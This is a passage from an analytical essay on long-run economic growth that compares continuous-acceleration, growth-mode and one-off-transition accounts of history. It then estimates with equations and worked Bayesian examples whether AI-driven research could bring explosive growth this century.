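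Hanson's date for the next growth mode depends on what he counts. If the industrial mode ends after as much growth in world output as hunting or farming brought, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting put it between 2067 and 2120. Some of these dates come from treating the evolution of animal brains as an even earlier mode, in which maximum brain size doubled every 34 million years. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson forecast a doubling time between a week and a month. He thought the most likely cause was machines that could replace human labour, because labour is the economy's largest input and improvements to any smaller sector would have too little effect.

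The precision of Hanson's estimate of a doubling time of about two weeks, which he called "remarkably precise", is misleading because the estimate rests on three transitions, one of which is about brains rather than output. His sum of four curves fits the record almost as well and gives doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years. Output that doubles every four years grows at 19% a year, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. The choice between two similar formulas therefore determines whether output in the next mode doubles once every four years or more than a hundred times. In the abstract of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the later version of the paper, Hanson is more cautious and writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

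Roodman's more basic objection is that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means that the beginnings of industry already existed two million years ago but were too small to notice. The equation makes growth depend on the date and doesn't explain how the state of the economy produces a new growth mode. Hanson proposes that a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy is large, dense or technically advanced enough, but the equation he fitted doesn't include this threshold.

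### A single transition

Garfinkel favours the view that the Industrial Revolution changed how growth works. In his account, some barrier disappeared or some new feedback began, and the world moved from slow to fast growth over a few centuries. He thinks earlier growth was probably an irregular mixture of surges and declines below some rough maximum rate, rather than a clean exponential.

His main reason is that most prominent economic historians describe the period this way. Robert Allen, for example, argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high, which gave employers a strong reason to replace workers with machines, and that England had cheap coal to run them. Trade and manufacturing also encouraged literacy. Together these conditions made invention worth paying for, and invention then sustained growth and spread to other countries.

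Growth also depends on location. If more people produce more ideas and therefore faster growth, China should have had an advantage over Britain, since it had about 30 times the population and comparable technology. Yet most of the important innovations came from Britain. More recently, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for long periods, which population cannot explain. Barriers such as bad institutions can hold growth down for decades, and most countries before 1800 may have faced such barriers.

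Christiano regards where and exactly when industrialisation began as noise. A delay of 500 years is small in a 12,000-year record, and he thinks China might well have industrialised within a few centuries if Europe had not. He also questions Garfinkel's list of things that changed, which includes energy, education, transport, finance, law, culture and organised research. If these changed independently, they should have produced gradual acceleration, so a sudden transition requires explaining why they changed together. Garfinkel replies that they did change within the same few centuries, and that histories such as Allen's connect several of them, though never completely.

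The timing of coal complicates any simple version of the transition. Garfinkel agrees that coal mattered little to growth before the 19th century, while world growth was already rising between 1500 and 1800. He attributes that earlier rise mainly to trade and American crops. The "one-off" event then becomes two linked surges, this one and a later one from machines and fossil fuels. This account may be accurate, but it makes the event harder to distinguish from a few centuries of continuous acceleration.

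Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, suggested why episodic and continuous growth can look alike. Each new technology or institution raises output until it has been applied wherever it is useful. Growth looks smooth when these gains come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. Even a brilliant improvement in manufacturing would have had little effect on total output in 1300, when most people farmed. The same economy can therefore look episodic when examined in detail but continuous in a world total.

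### Simplicity and fit

| | Continuous noisy acceleration | Successive modes | One-off transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters to fit | 4 in Roodman's equation | 8 in each of Hanson's models | At least 5 |
| Growth from 1500 to 1960 | Expects acceleration, but less than the 19th century brought | Needs an extra mode or a very slow changeover | Fits if the transition lasted more than four centuries |
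| Growth since 1960 | Far too high | Too high | Roughly right if growth settled at a new rate |
| Cause | A larger economy produces more innovation | A faster way of growing becomes possible at a certain scale | A barrier falls or a new feedback begins |

A minimal one-off model needs five parameters: a starting level, two growth rates, and the date and length of the transition. Garfinkel never wrote down an equation, so the number could be higher.

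Christiano argues that extra parameters should count against a model. A model with more parameters can fit more possible histories, so before anyone looks at the data, any one version of it is less likely to be right. He thinks people take the three-exponential model seriously mainly because of the familiar idea that farming and industry were revolutions. He says Garfinkel cannot reject ancient population figures as guesswork and then rely on folklore to decide which models deserve attention.

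Hanson's modes fit well enough to justify their extra parameters if the alternative is a smooth hyperbola. A simple hyperbola has about three parameters. With Hanson's 54 data points, the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for complexity, favours adding five more if they reduce the squared errors by about a third. Hanson's reduced the average error by more than 80%. But Roodman's version of the hyperbola includes random shocks, which allow history to depart far from the smooth curve. Neighbouring data points are also not independent, so the 54 provide less evidence than the same number of independent points would. Christiano expected, but did not show, that Roodman's equation would do better in a comparison that made equal allowance for noise.

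Simplicity is also a weaker guide here than in physics. Garfinkel finds it hard to believe that one variable, a noise term and a few constants could describe the economies of foragers, farmers and factory workers. Judging models only by their number of parameters leaves out historical evidence about land, energy and institutions, which is rough but should still count.

The data after 1500 favour continuous acceleration over a sharp step, because growth rose over several centuries instead of jumping to its modern rate. Garfinkel replies that a transition need not be sharp, especially for the world as a whole, since industry took a long time to spread. That is reasonable, but it means he can accommodate the acceleration without having predicted it.

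Growth since 1960 is evidence against the continuous model. Christiano argues that the model can accommodate a 500-year delay in Chinese industrialisation, because chance should shift dates by about one doubling time and output then took centuries to double. By the same standard, chance should now shift dates by only two or three decades. World output has doubled about three times since 1960 without any lasting acceleration, so the recent slowdown fits the continuous model worse than a medieval delay of several centuries would have.

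Overall, the evidence counts against a smooth process with constant parameters, but it does not show which description should replace it. Roodman himself thinks it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

### What each description implies for future growth

If continuous acceleration is right, the slowdown since 1960 is a deviation and growth should eventually speed up again. Hanson's modes also imply faster growth, but it would stay near its present rate, or rise gradually, and then jump to a much higher one. Roodman points out that Hanson could have taken his logic further, since a mode that doubled output every few weeks might give way to an even faster one within days, which again leads to something like infinite growth.

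Karnofsky draws the same conclusion in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. If better data showed that history was a series of modes, he would still expect a good chance of explosive growth this century, though he would consider the argument somewhat weaker. He also notes no strong reason to think that modes follow a regular pattern. This seriously limits Hanson's forecast, because both the speed and the date of his next mode depend on such a pattern.

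Only the one-off transition removes the historical reason to expect another acceleration. If the Industrial Revolution removed a one-time barrier, growth could continue at roughly its new rate, or it could fade. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay suggested that there may be a limited number of transformative inventions, most of them made in the last 200 years, and that growth will fall toward zero as they run out. A further acceleration would still be possible in either case, but a forecaster would need evidence from outside the growth record to expect one.

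The weak point of this position is the earlier transition to farming. If farming also raised the growth rate, the Industrial Revolution was the second such event, which raises the question of how likely a third is. Garfinkel accepts this and says that someone fully convinced of the episodic view should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. He sets no deadline, so this is not a probability for the present century. In the earlier count of doublings, including farming raised the chance of another acceleration from 21% to 35%.

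A forecaster who wants to keep the lower figure has to argue that farming belongs to a different kind of history. Garfinkel gives some reasons to think so. He suspects that biological evolution and climate explain most changes in population before farming, and foragers who moved constantly could not accumulate much capital. But those reasons also suggest that farming changed how growth works, as he says industry did.

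## Explaining the slowdown since the 1960s and what could reverse it

Growth accelerated for several centuries and stopped accelerating around 1960. The best-developed explanation is that people stopped having more children as they got richer. This gives forecasters of steady growth a reason to think that the forces behind earlier accelerations no longer operate. But the same theory implies that growth will slow once population stops growing, and describes how growth could accelerate again.

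### How people, ideas and output reinforced each other

The theory starts from a difference between ideas and other inputs to production. Only one factory can use a particular machine, but any number of factories can use the same solar panel design. If a country doubled its workers and equipment, it could copy every factory and double its output without any new ideas. If its technology improved as well, output would more than double, a result economists call increasing returns. Davidson takes this argument from the economist Paul Romer.

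A larger population also has more ideas. In 1960 the economist Simon Kuznets argued, as Roodman notes, that it contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. The theory only requires each person to have a small chance of inventing something useful. For most of history, extra output supported more people, because most families lived near subsistence and better harvests kept more children alive. The larger population came up with the next improvement sooner, which supported still more people.

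The standard equation for ideas comes from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give its usual form as

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology and $L$ is the number of people looking for ideas. If $\lambda = 1$, twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. If they duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is lower. The number $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology, $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, which falls as technology improves unless more people join the search.

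In a subsistence economy, $L$ is the whole population. Income per person is proportional to $A L^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ measures how much crowding on the land lowers income, as in the earlier equation for English wages. If income stays at subsistence, $L^{\alpha}$ must rise in proportion to $A$. Substituting this into the growth rate of technology gives

$$\frac{1}{L}\frac{dL}{dt}\propto L^{\lambda-\alpha\beta}$$

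This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect of $\lambda-\alpha\beta$. If $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\beta = 2$, ideas get harder to find so quickly that each doubling of technology requires four times as many people to keep technology growing at the same rate. But the scale effect is still 1/3, so the growth rate doubles whenever population rises eight-fold.

The best direct evidence for this theory comes from places whose people could not share ideas. Davidson describes Kremer's comparison of five regions that were cut off from each other about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by population 10,000 years earlier. Two random rankings of five regions would match about once in 120 tries. But Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, which alone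 might explain its lead.

The theory does not imply that large countries should grow faster than small ones. Jones pointed out that Belgium grows mainly by using ideas that other people invented. Garfinkel asked why Britain industrialised before China, which had far more people. Jones's point is only part of the answer, because ideas travelled slowly in the 18th century.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

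In Scott Alexander's *1960*, the loop broke in two stages. First, technology began to improve faster than population could grow, because people can only have and keep alive so many children. From then on, growth raised incomes as well as population. Alexander dates this change to about 1650 in England. He suggests that the Industrial Revolution changed what growth produced but left total output on its old path. Roodman's tests are evidence against the claim about total output, because they suggest that growth broke with its past pattern in the 19th century.

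Later, as people became richer, they began to have fewer children, a change Davidson dates to about 1880 in the developed countries. More output no longer led to more people, only to richer and better-educated ones. As Alexander puts it, industrial economies turned money into tractors instead of people, and tractors can't invent things. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s, which is why Alexander dates the end of the acceleration to 1960 rather than 1880.

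The timing of the fall in births fits the slowdown at the frontier fairly well, but it fits the slowdown in the world economy after 1960 less well. At the frontier, birth rates fell from about 1880, and growth in output per person stopped rising around 1900, when the smaller generations were reaching adulthood. World growth fell from 5.2% a year in 1962–1970 to 3.1% in the 1980s, according to the World Bank figures given earlier. Slower population growth directly accounts for only about 0.3 points of that fall, and slower growth in output per person accounts for the other 1.8. A shortage of inventors can't explain much of this, because children born in 1970 were too young to do research before about 1990. The end of post-war rebuilding in Europe and Japan is a more likely cause.

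A rival explanation is that new ideas became much harder to find in the 20th century. Davidson tested this by changing one assumption at a time in several growth models. Growth kept accelerating when population continued to rise with output, even if ideas got harder to find as quickly as they actually have. It stopped accelerating once population no longer responded to output, even if ideas got harder to find much more slowly than that. He concluded that births were probably the main cause, but accepts that it is reasonable to be unsure.

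### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Growth at the frontier did not collapse when birth rates fell, because the number of researchers kept rising. The ideas equation shows how many are needed. Technology grows at the rate $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, and this stays constant only if $L^{\lambda}$ grows as fast as $A^{\beta}$. If the research workforce grows at a rate $n$ and technology at a rate $g$, this means that $\lambda n=\beta g$, or

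$$g=\frac{\lambda n}{\beta}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, technology grows at 2% a year only if the research workforce grows at 4%. After about 35 years, technology has doubled and ideas are four times as hard to find, but there are also four times as many researchers, so growth is still 2%.

This table shows what happens if technology is growing at 2% today and growth of the research workforce suddenly changes:

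| Growth of the research workforce | Growth of technology after 75 years | Technology after 75 years (today = 1) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 2.0% | 4.5 | Growth stays at 2% |
| 1% a year | 0.8% | 2.3 | Growth approaches 0.5% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 2.0 | Growth approaches zero |
| -1% a year | 0.3% | 1.8 | Technology never exceeds 2.2 |

If output per person rises in line with technology, it would double in 75 years with a constant research workforce. That is the low end of the range that Müller and colleagues' model gives for the frontier.

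Jones has also studied the case of a shrinking population. Slow population growth allows technology to improve indefinitely, but a steady decline puts a ceiling on it. If the workforce shrinks at a rate $m$ and technology grows at $g_0$ today, technology can eventually rise by a factor of at most

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta g_0}{\lambda m}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a decline of 1% a year, this is the square root of 5, or about 2.2. Each generation of researchers is smaller than the last and faces harder problems, so living standards level off while the population continues to shrink. If the whole population also declines at 1% a year, total output in this example peaks after 18 years, only 8% above its present level, and then falls.

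These figures are an illustration. An actual decline would begin later, because world population doesn't peak until late this century in the median projection described earlier. The research workforce can also grow faster than the population if a larger share of people do research, as has happened in the United States. Many people in poorer countries who could become researchers don't yet have the chance. A rising share could sustain growth for decades, but not forever, because it can't exceed 100%.

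Davidson thinks it is about 75% likely that the steady growth of recent times ultimately depended on exponential population growth. Since the United Nations projects that population growth will slow, he expects growth in output per person to slow too, unless AI prevents this. Someone who extends the American trend to 2100 is therefore making an optimistic assumption about the number of researchers, probably without realizing it.

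### Why constant growth is hard to explain

In most growth models, economists simply assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. When Roodman instead let every input depend on output, his model almost never produced steady growth. He concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

In the ideas equation, technology grows at a constant rate with a fixed number of researchers only if $\beta$ is exactly zero. Growth fades if $\beta$ is slightly positive, and technology reaches infinity at a finite date if it is slightly negative. Davidson found that many other theories also produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, often with no clear reason why it would.

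Jones's solution is to let $\beta$ be positive and explain steady growth by steady population growth, which at least has a basis in biology. But US population growth fell by about three-quarters between the 1820s and the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at much the same rate. A rising share of researchers and more ideas from abroad could have made up the difference. In that case, the famous straight line is partly a coincidence, because several trends happened to offset each other.

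The economist Pietro Peretto proposed a different solution in 2020. In his model, more research would by itself make growth accelerate, but it also attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly. The two effects cancel out without finely tuned numbers. Davidson took this as a small reason to expect steady growth, but he found some of the model's implications hard to believe. In the model, the number of firms has to grow faster than the population, and a law against starting new firms would send output to infinity.

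Constant growth could still continue. The American economy stayed close to its trend for more than a century without economists agreeing on the cause. But a forecaster who doesn't know why growth has been steady has little basis for saying what would change it. Davidson concluded that the last century may have been a transition, and he widened his range of forecasts in both directions.

### How machines could restart the loop

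The loop broke because extra output stopped producing extra researchers. AI systems able to do research could repair it, because people could spend extra output on building more of them. The systems would have to be cheap enough to build and run in large numbers, but they would not have to be more intelligent than people.

To see what this would do to growth, suppose that machines can do everything a worker can, including research. Let $K$ be the stock of machines, which grows as people reinvest output, and let $\alpha$ now be the share of production that depends on land and other resources that nobody can increase. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines grows at a rate proportional to $A K^{-\alpha}$, and technology grows at a rate proportional to $K^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. Technology settles into growing $(\lambda+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$ times as fast as the stock of machines. Growth accelerates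 if this ratio is greater than $\alpha$, which simplifies to

$$\lambda>\alpha\beta$$

This is the same condition that applied to the subsistence economy, with machines in place of people. It is easier to meet today because land and natural resources matter less to production than they did when most people farmed.

Meeting the condition does not by itself produce explosive growth this century. With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the scale effect for output is about 0.21, and an economy that started at 3% growth would take about 140 years to reach 30%. If automation had already raised growth to 10%, reaching 30% would take about 32 years. How much automation raises growth at the start therefore matters as much as whether the economy meets the condition. The initial rise could be large, since it takes two decades to raise and train a worker but much less time to build a machine.

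Davidson gives three arguments that advanced AI could cause explosive growth, meaning growth above 30% a year. One is the renewed loop between ideas and output. He also considers models economists designed to explain the steady growth of recent times. In those models, extra equipment adds less and less, as when a company keeps buying laptops after every worker has one. This limit would disappear if machines could replace the workers too. They would not need to be perfect replacements, because in many of the models growth becomes explosive if some quantity of machinery, however large, can take the place of any worker.

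These two arguments depend on the same assumption about what AI will be able to do, so they are less independent than they appear. Davidson's remaining argument does not involve AI. Growth has risen greatly in the past for reasons that economists don't fully understand, and he thinks 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise.

In his conclusion, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that good enough AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. The result is a minimum, so it is consistent with his estimate elsewhere of about 30%. He wrote in 2021, and progress in AI since then affects the chance that such AI arrives in time much more than the chance that it then causes explosive growth.

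Davidson also adjusted Roodman's curve for the slow growth of recent decades. The original curve starts from about twice the actual growth rate and gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. When Davidson started from the actual rate of about 3.5%, the date was about 40 years later, but still before 2100. The adjusted curve assumes that acceleration resumes immediately.

### Objections to renewed acceleration

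Davidson replies to many objections, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate again later in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises several of the same objections to a more extreme claim, that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. Refuting the extreme claim would not rule out explosive growth, because large numbers of machines with ordinary human abilities could be enough to cause it.

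**Tasks that resist automation.** People have automated a great deal of work since 1900 without making growth accelerate. A likely reason is that production depends on the tasks they have not yet automated. In Davidson's example, machines make unlimited bread and cheese but people still assemble the sandwiches, so the number of sandwiches depends on how fast those people work. Farming shows the same effect on a larger scale. It became so productive that food is now a small part of rich countries' economies, and further improvements barely affect total output.

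Philippe Aghion and his co-authors built this into a growth model in which a single essential task can hold back the whole economy. Davidson finds the objection partly convincing, but replies that AI might eventually do every task, or firms might reorganise work to avoid the ones it can't do. Some tasks, such as caring for the sick, could remain because people want a human to do them.

Output could still rise greatly even if some tasks can never be automated. If machines took over nine-tenths of all work and the people they replaced moved to the remaining tenth, output could rise ten-fold before the remaining tasks limited it. At 30% growth a year, this would take just under nine years, a rise unlike any in the historical record.

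One explanation for the slowdown is that ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research as at the start. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

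He is right, but the growth models already include this effect as $\beta$. The outcome depends on the size of $\beta$, and the chip example is more encouraging than it sounds. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while difficulty rose 18-fold, which implies a $\beta$ of only about 0.2 if $\lambda = 1$. With that value and $\alpha = 0.1$, the machine economy described above would take about 67 years to go from 3% to 30% growth, instead of 140. Drug research looks much worse, and nobody knows which field the economy as a whole will resemble. Ideas would have to get harder to find very quickly to stop the loop completely, but the rising difficulty could easily delay it beyond 2100.

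**Physical limits.** New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad adds that people need time to mine materials, build plants and generate power, and that one slow step can delay all the others. Davidson replies that China's economy grew by 9.5% a year for four decades, that some businesses grow at 30%, and that bacteria can double every ten minutes. China is the most relevant example, although it was copying technology that already existed elsewhere. The bacteria show only that very fast growth is physically possible where food is plentiful.

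Davidson also expects large profits to give people a strong reason to remove any obstacle. Recent experience suggests profits are not always enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition helped end at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Davidson gives less than a 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth. This is probably the weakest part of his estimate, and he says he spent very little time on the question.

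Thorstad argues that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and no large economy has ever grown at 30% a year. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% was unprecedented in 1400 and growth of 3% was unprecedented around 1900, so anyone who had relied on precedent would have been wrong twice. The 1400 figure depends on the same poor data that Garfinkel criticised. The 1900 figure is more reliable, and it shows that lack of precedent can't justify putting the probability of such growth near zero, though it still justifies asking for better evidence than a model can provide.

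**Weak returns to computing power.** Thorstad also cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures. He invited his opponents to name a measure of machine intelligence that had improved exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since published a candidate, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length has been doubling every few months. Neither kind of measure settles whether returns to computing power are weak, since the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. The feedback loop depends mainly on how much research speeds up when AI systems improve. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this speed-up does not depend on the scale used to measure capability.

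### The evidence in late 2026

Output statistics do not yet show a new acceleration. The World Bank expects the world economy to grow by only 2.6% this year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, reports that US growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024, one of which was 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. FAI also used a simple statistical model of growth since late 2020 to work out what would count as a break from trend. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the model's 99% range, but a quarter at 5% would not. A modest boom next year would therefore be weak evidence that growth had entered a new era.

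Firms report small effects as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, slightly less than 0.5% a year. That gain would be useful but far too small to double the growth rate.

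These figures suggest that explosive growth is unlikely in the next few years, but they are weaker evidence about later decades, because new technologies can take a long time to affect output. The economist William Nordhaus looked in US data up to 2014 for signs that would appear before explosive growth, such as rising productivity growth and a larger share of income going to capital. Davidson reports that five of Nordhaus's seven tests showed no movement toward explosive growth. The other two showed movement so slow that growth would become explosive only around 2100.

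Cunningham and colleagues looked for signs within AI research itself, where the loop should appear first. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if

$$r\times e\times c>1$$

where $r$ is how fast AI algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort, $e$ is how much better AI systems add to research effort, and $c$ is how much better algorithms improve AI systems. They estimate that $r$ is about 1, since algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests, and on that scale $c$ is about 6.5. So $e$ has to be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15. In other words, each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15% more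 productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have needed to become nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

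This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of $r$. One study the economists cite finds that algorithms improve ten-fold each year, not three-fold. If everything else stayed the same, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the engineers' figure. But research effort may also be growing faster than the economists assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calculation a loose first draft and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

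Even if AI research began to accelerate by itself, the wider economy might not grow faster. AI systems could become very good at improving algorithms, where they can check results quickly, without getting much better at the varied work that makes up most of GWP. Conversely, AI progress could speed up even if AI systems were mediocre researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which AI raises output or company revenue, and people spend the proceeds on more chips and data.

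Rapid progress in AI is not enough to show that the progress has become self-sustaining. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that depends on whether feedback grows faster than the difficulty of further research. More productive research speeds up progress in the model without making it self-sustaining. Progress can also become self-sustaining before it visibly accelerates, and it can stop being so if research gets harder. When companies learn from each other's improvements, progress can be self-sustaining across the industry even if it is not within any one company, so measurements from a single laboratory could miss it.

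## Stating "maybe, maybe not" as probabilities

Economists can roughly explain why growth stopped accelerating and how machines might restart the acceleration, but they can't say whether or when that will happen. Paul Christiano wrote in 2020 that his only conclusion from history was "maybe, maybe not". He was replying to Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which criticizes the evidence for a long hyperbolic trend. Christiano said the essay would have affected his forecasts if he had been claiming that growth models make a takeoff very likely soon. But he did not see how Garfinkel's points would change his actual conclusion, even if Garfinkel was right wherever they disagreed.

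Christiano still considered this a very important change from the recent-past prior, which he said he might otherwise have taken very seriously. He says the main effect on him is that he looks at what is actually happening in technology. A forecaster could predict growth without doing that if renewed acceleration had a 1% chance, but not if it had a 30% chance.

His position seems to conflict with his earlier post, *Hyperbolic growth*, which said the smart money was on acceleration eventually continuing. He explained that he had meant acceleration was the single most likely path, and that any specific path is still not very likely. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to renewed acceleration, 25% to steady growth, 25% to a slow decline in growth and 20% to everything else, including collapse. Acceleration is then the most likely path, but there is a 70% chance it won't happen. The post also gave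 no deadline for "eventually", so it implies less about this century than it seems to.

Garfinkel's conclusion is closer to this than his long argument with Christiano suggests. He wrote that there is less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people might suppose, which is compatible with "maybe, maybe not". Christiano argued that if growth has sped up in a few revolutions, and nobody can say in advance what such a revolution looks like, a forecaster learns only that acceleration sometimes happens and might happen soon. Garfinkel agreed that his more complicated account of history implies more ignorance, and thought this might be the correct response.

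Christiano is right that "maybe, maybe not" still applies after Garfinkel's critique, but the critique can change the probability those words represent a good deal, as a worked example shows.

### A worked example

Every input in this example is an assumption, chosen to show how the reasoning works. Suppose there are two possibilities. Under stable growth, the chance of a large acceleration is 0.1% per century. Under changeable growth, it is 30%. A forecaster with a strong recent-past prior gives stable growth 95% and changeable growth 5% before looking at history. The chance of a large acceleration this century is then

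$$0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.30\approx 0.016$$

or 1.6%. Nearly all of it comes from the small weight on changeable growth.

The forecaster then learns that growth accelerated greatly at least once in the three centuries from about 1575 to 1875. The chance of this is 0.3% under stable growth and 65.7% under changeable growth, which is one minus 0.7 cubed. After that came about 150 years without another large acceleration, at least in output per person at the frontier. The chance of this is 99.9% under stable growth and 58.6% under changeable growth. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these chances at each step:

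$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.657}{0.0030}\times\frac{0.586}{0.999}\approx 6.8$$

The odds are now 6.8 to 1 in favour of changeable growth, a probability of 87%, and the chance of a large acceleration in the next hundred years is about 26%. The 150 steady years lowered that chance by only two percentage points, from 28%, because a long steady stretch is fairly common even if growth is changeable. An industrial revolution is much stronger evidence, because it is almost impossible if growth is stable.

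The forecaster would have had to start out more than 99.8% sure of stable growth to finish below 5%. Less extreme differences in starting opinion shrink with evidence. Someone who initially gave changeable growth a 1% chance instead of 5% would have started with a forecast of 0.4% instead of 1.6%, a four-fold difference. After the same evidence, that person's forecast would be 17% instead of 26%.

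But the example so far leaves out Garfinkel's preferred explanation, a one-off transition. Suppose the forecaster starts with 90% on stable growth, 5% on changeable growth and 5% on a one-off transition. The third possibility gives a 50% chance to the acceleration that happened, and only a 1% chance per century to a repeat:

| | Stable growth | Changeable growth | One-off transition |
|---|---|---|---|
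| Starting probability | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a large acceleration, 1575–1875 | 0.3% | 65.7% | 50% |
| Chance of no further one since | 99.9% | 58.6% | 98.5% |
| Probability after the evidence | 6% | 41% | 53% |
| Chance of one in the next hundred years | 0.1% | 30% | 1% |

The overall chance of a large acceleration in the next hundred years falls by half, to about 13%. For the 74 years left until 2100, the chance is 20% with two possibilities and 10% with three.

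### Which assumptions matter

The historical evidence reduces the probability of stable growth from 90% to 6%, but it hardly distinguishes between the other two possibilities, because both make an industrial revolution likely. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how likely a repeat of that revolution is. Roodman's continuous acceleration and Hanson's growth modes are both versions of changeable growth. The calculation doesn't use their exact curves, so they would affect the forecast only by implying a different chance of acceleration per century.

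Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the result can vary:

| Assumption changed | Chance of a large acceleration in a hundred years |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Changeable growth brings acceleration with a chance of 50% per century, not 30% | 19% |
| Changeable growth brings it with a chance of 10% per century | 4% |
| A one-off transition has a 10% chance per century of a repeat, not 1% | 18% |
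| A one-off transition gave the observed acceleration a 25% chance, not 50% | 17% |
| Changeable growth starts at 1%, not 5% | 4% |

Two of these changes bring the answer below 5%, so a defender of the recent-past prior can still keep a low forecast. With the original chances, they would have to start with a probability of about 24% for a one-off transition and 5% for changeable growth. That position is coherent, but it is quite different from assuming that growth has always been much the same. They would need a reason to think that the Industrial Revolution was a kind of event that doesn't recur, and that this was about five times as plausible as changeable growth before anyone looked at the growth record.

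The estimate also depends on starting in 1575. The fifteen centuries before then had no comparable acceleration, and if the chance were 30% in every century, a gap that long would occur only about 0.5% of the time. Including those centuries in the version with two possibilities lowers the estimate from 26% to about 1%.

Christiano would reply that the chance depends on how much the economy grows, not on how many years pass. On his list, output doubled only about twice before 1575, two or three times in the next three centuries and about six times since. Suppose the 30% applies to every 3.3 doublings, or a century of growth at the conventional forecast of 2.3%. Redoing the calculation in doublings gives 26% with two possibilities, as before, but only 6% when a one-off transition is included. The second figure is lower because an acceleration between 1575 and 1875 is no longer so likely if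 growth is changeable.

The estimates in the example therefore range from about 6% to 26%, even if everyone accepts the starting probabilities. The 30% is also fairly low compared with the earlier counts of doublings, which gave between 21% and 83% over three doublings. Someone who trusts the higher counts should arrive at an estimate above the example's range.

### Whether this century could be special

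Another argument for the recent-past prior starts from how long civilisation could last rather than from growth data. Civilisation could last for a great many centuries, and most of them can't be exceptional, so it seems unlikely that ours is. The best-known version comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He counts one time as more influential than another if an altruist who cares about the long-run future would rather give an extra unit of resources to someone working directly on that future at the first time than at the second. If civilisation lasts for $n$ centuries, he gives each a prior probability of $1/n$ of being the most influential.

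To get a rough value for $n$, he supposed that stars will keep forming for a trillion years and that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. That chance alone gives an expected future of a hundred million years, or a million centuries. Since the population may be larger early on, he also considered only the first tenth of this span, which gives a probability of 1 in 100,000.

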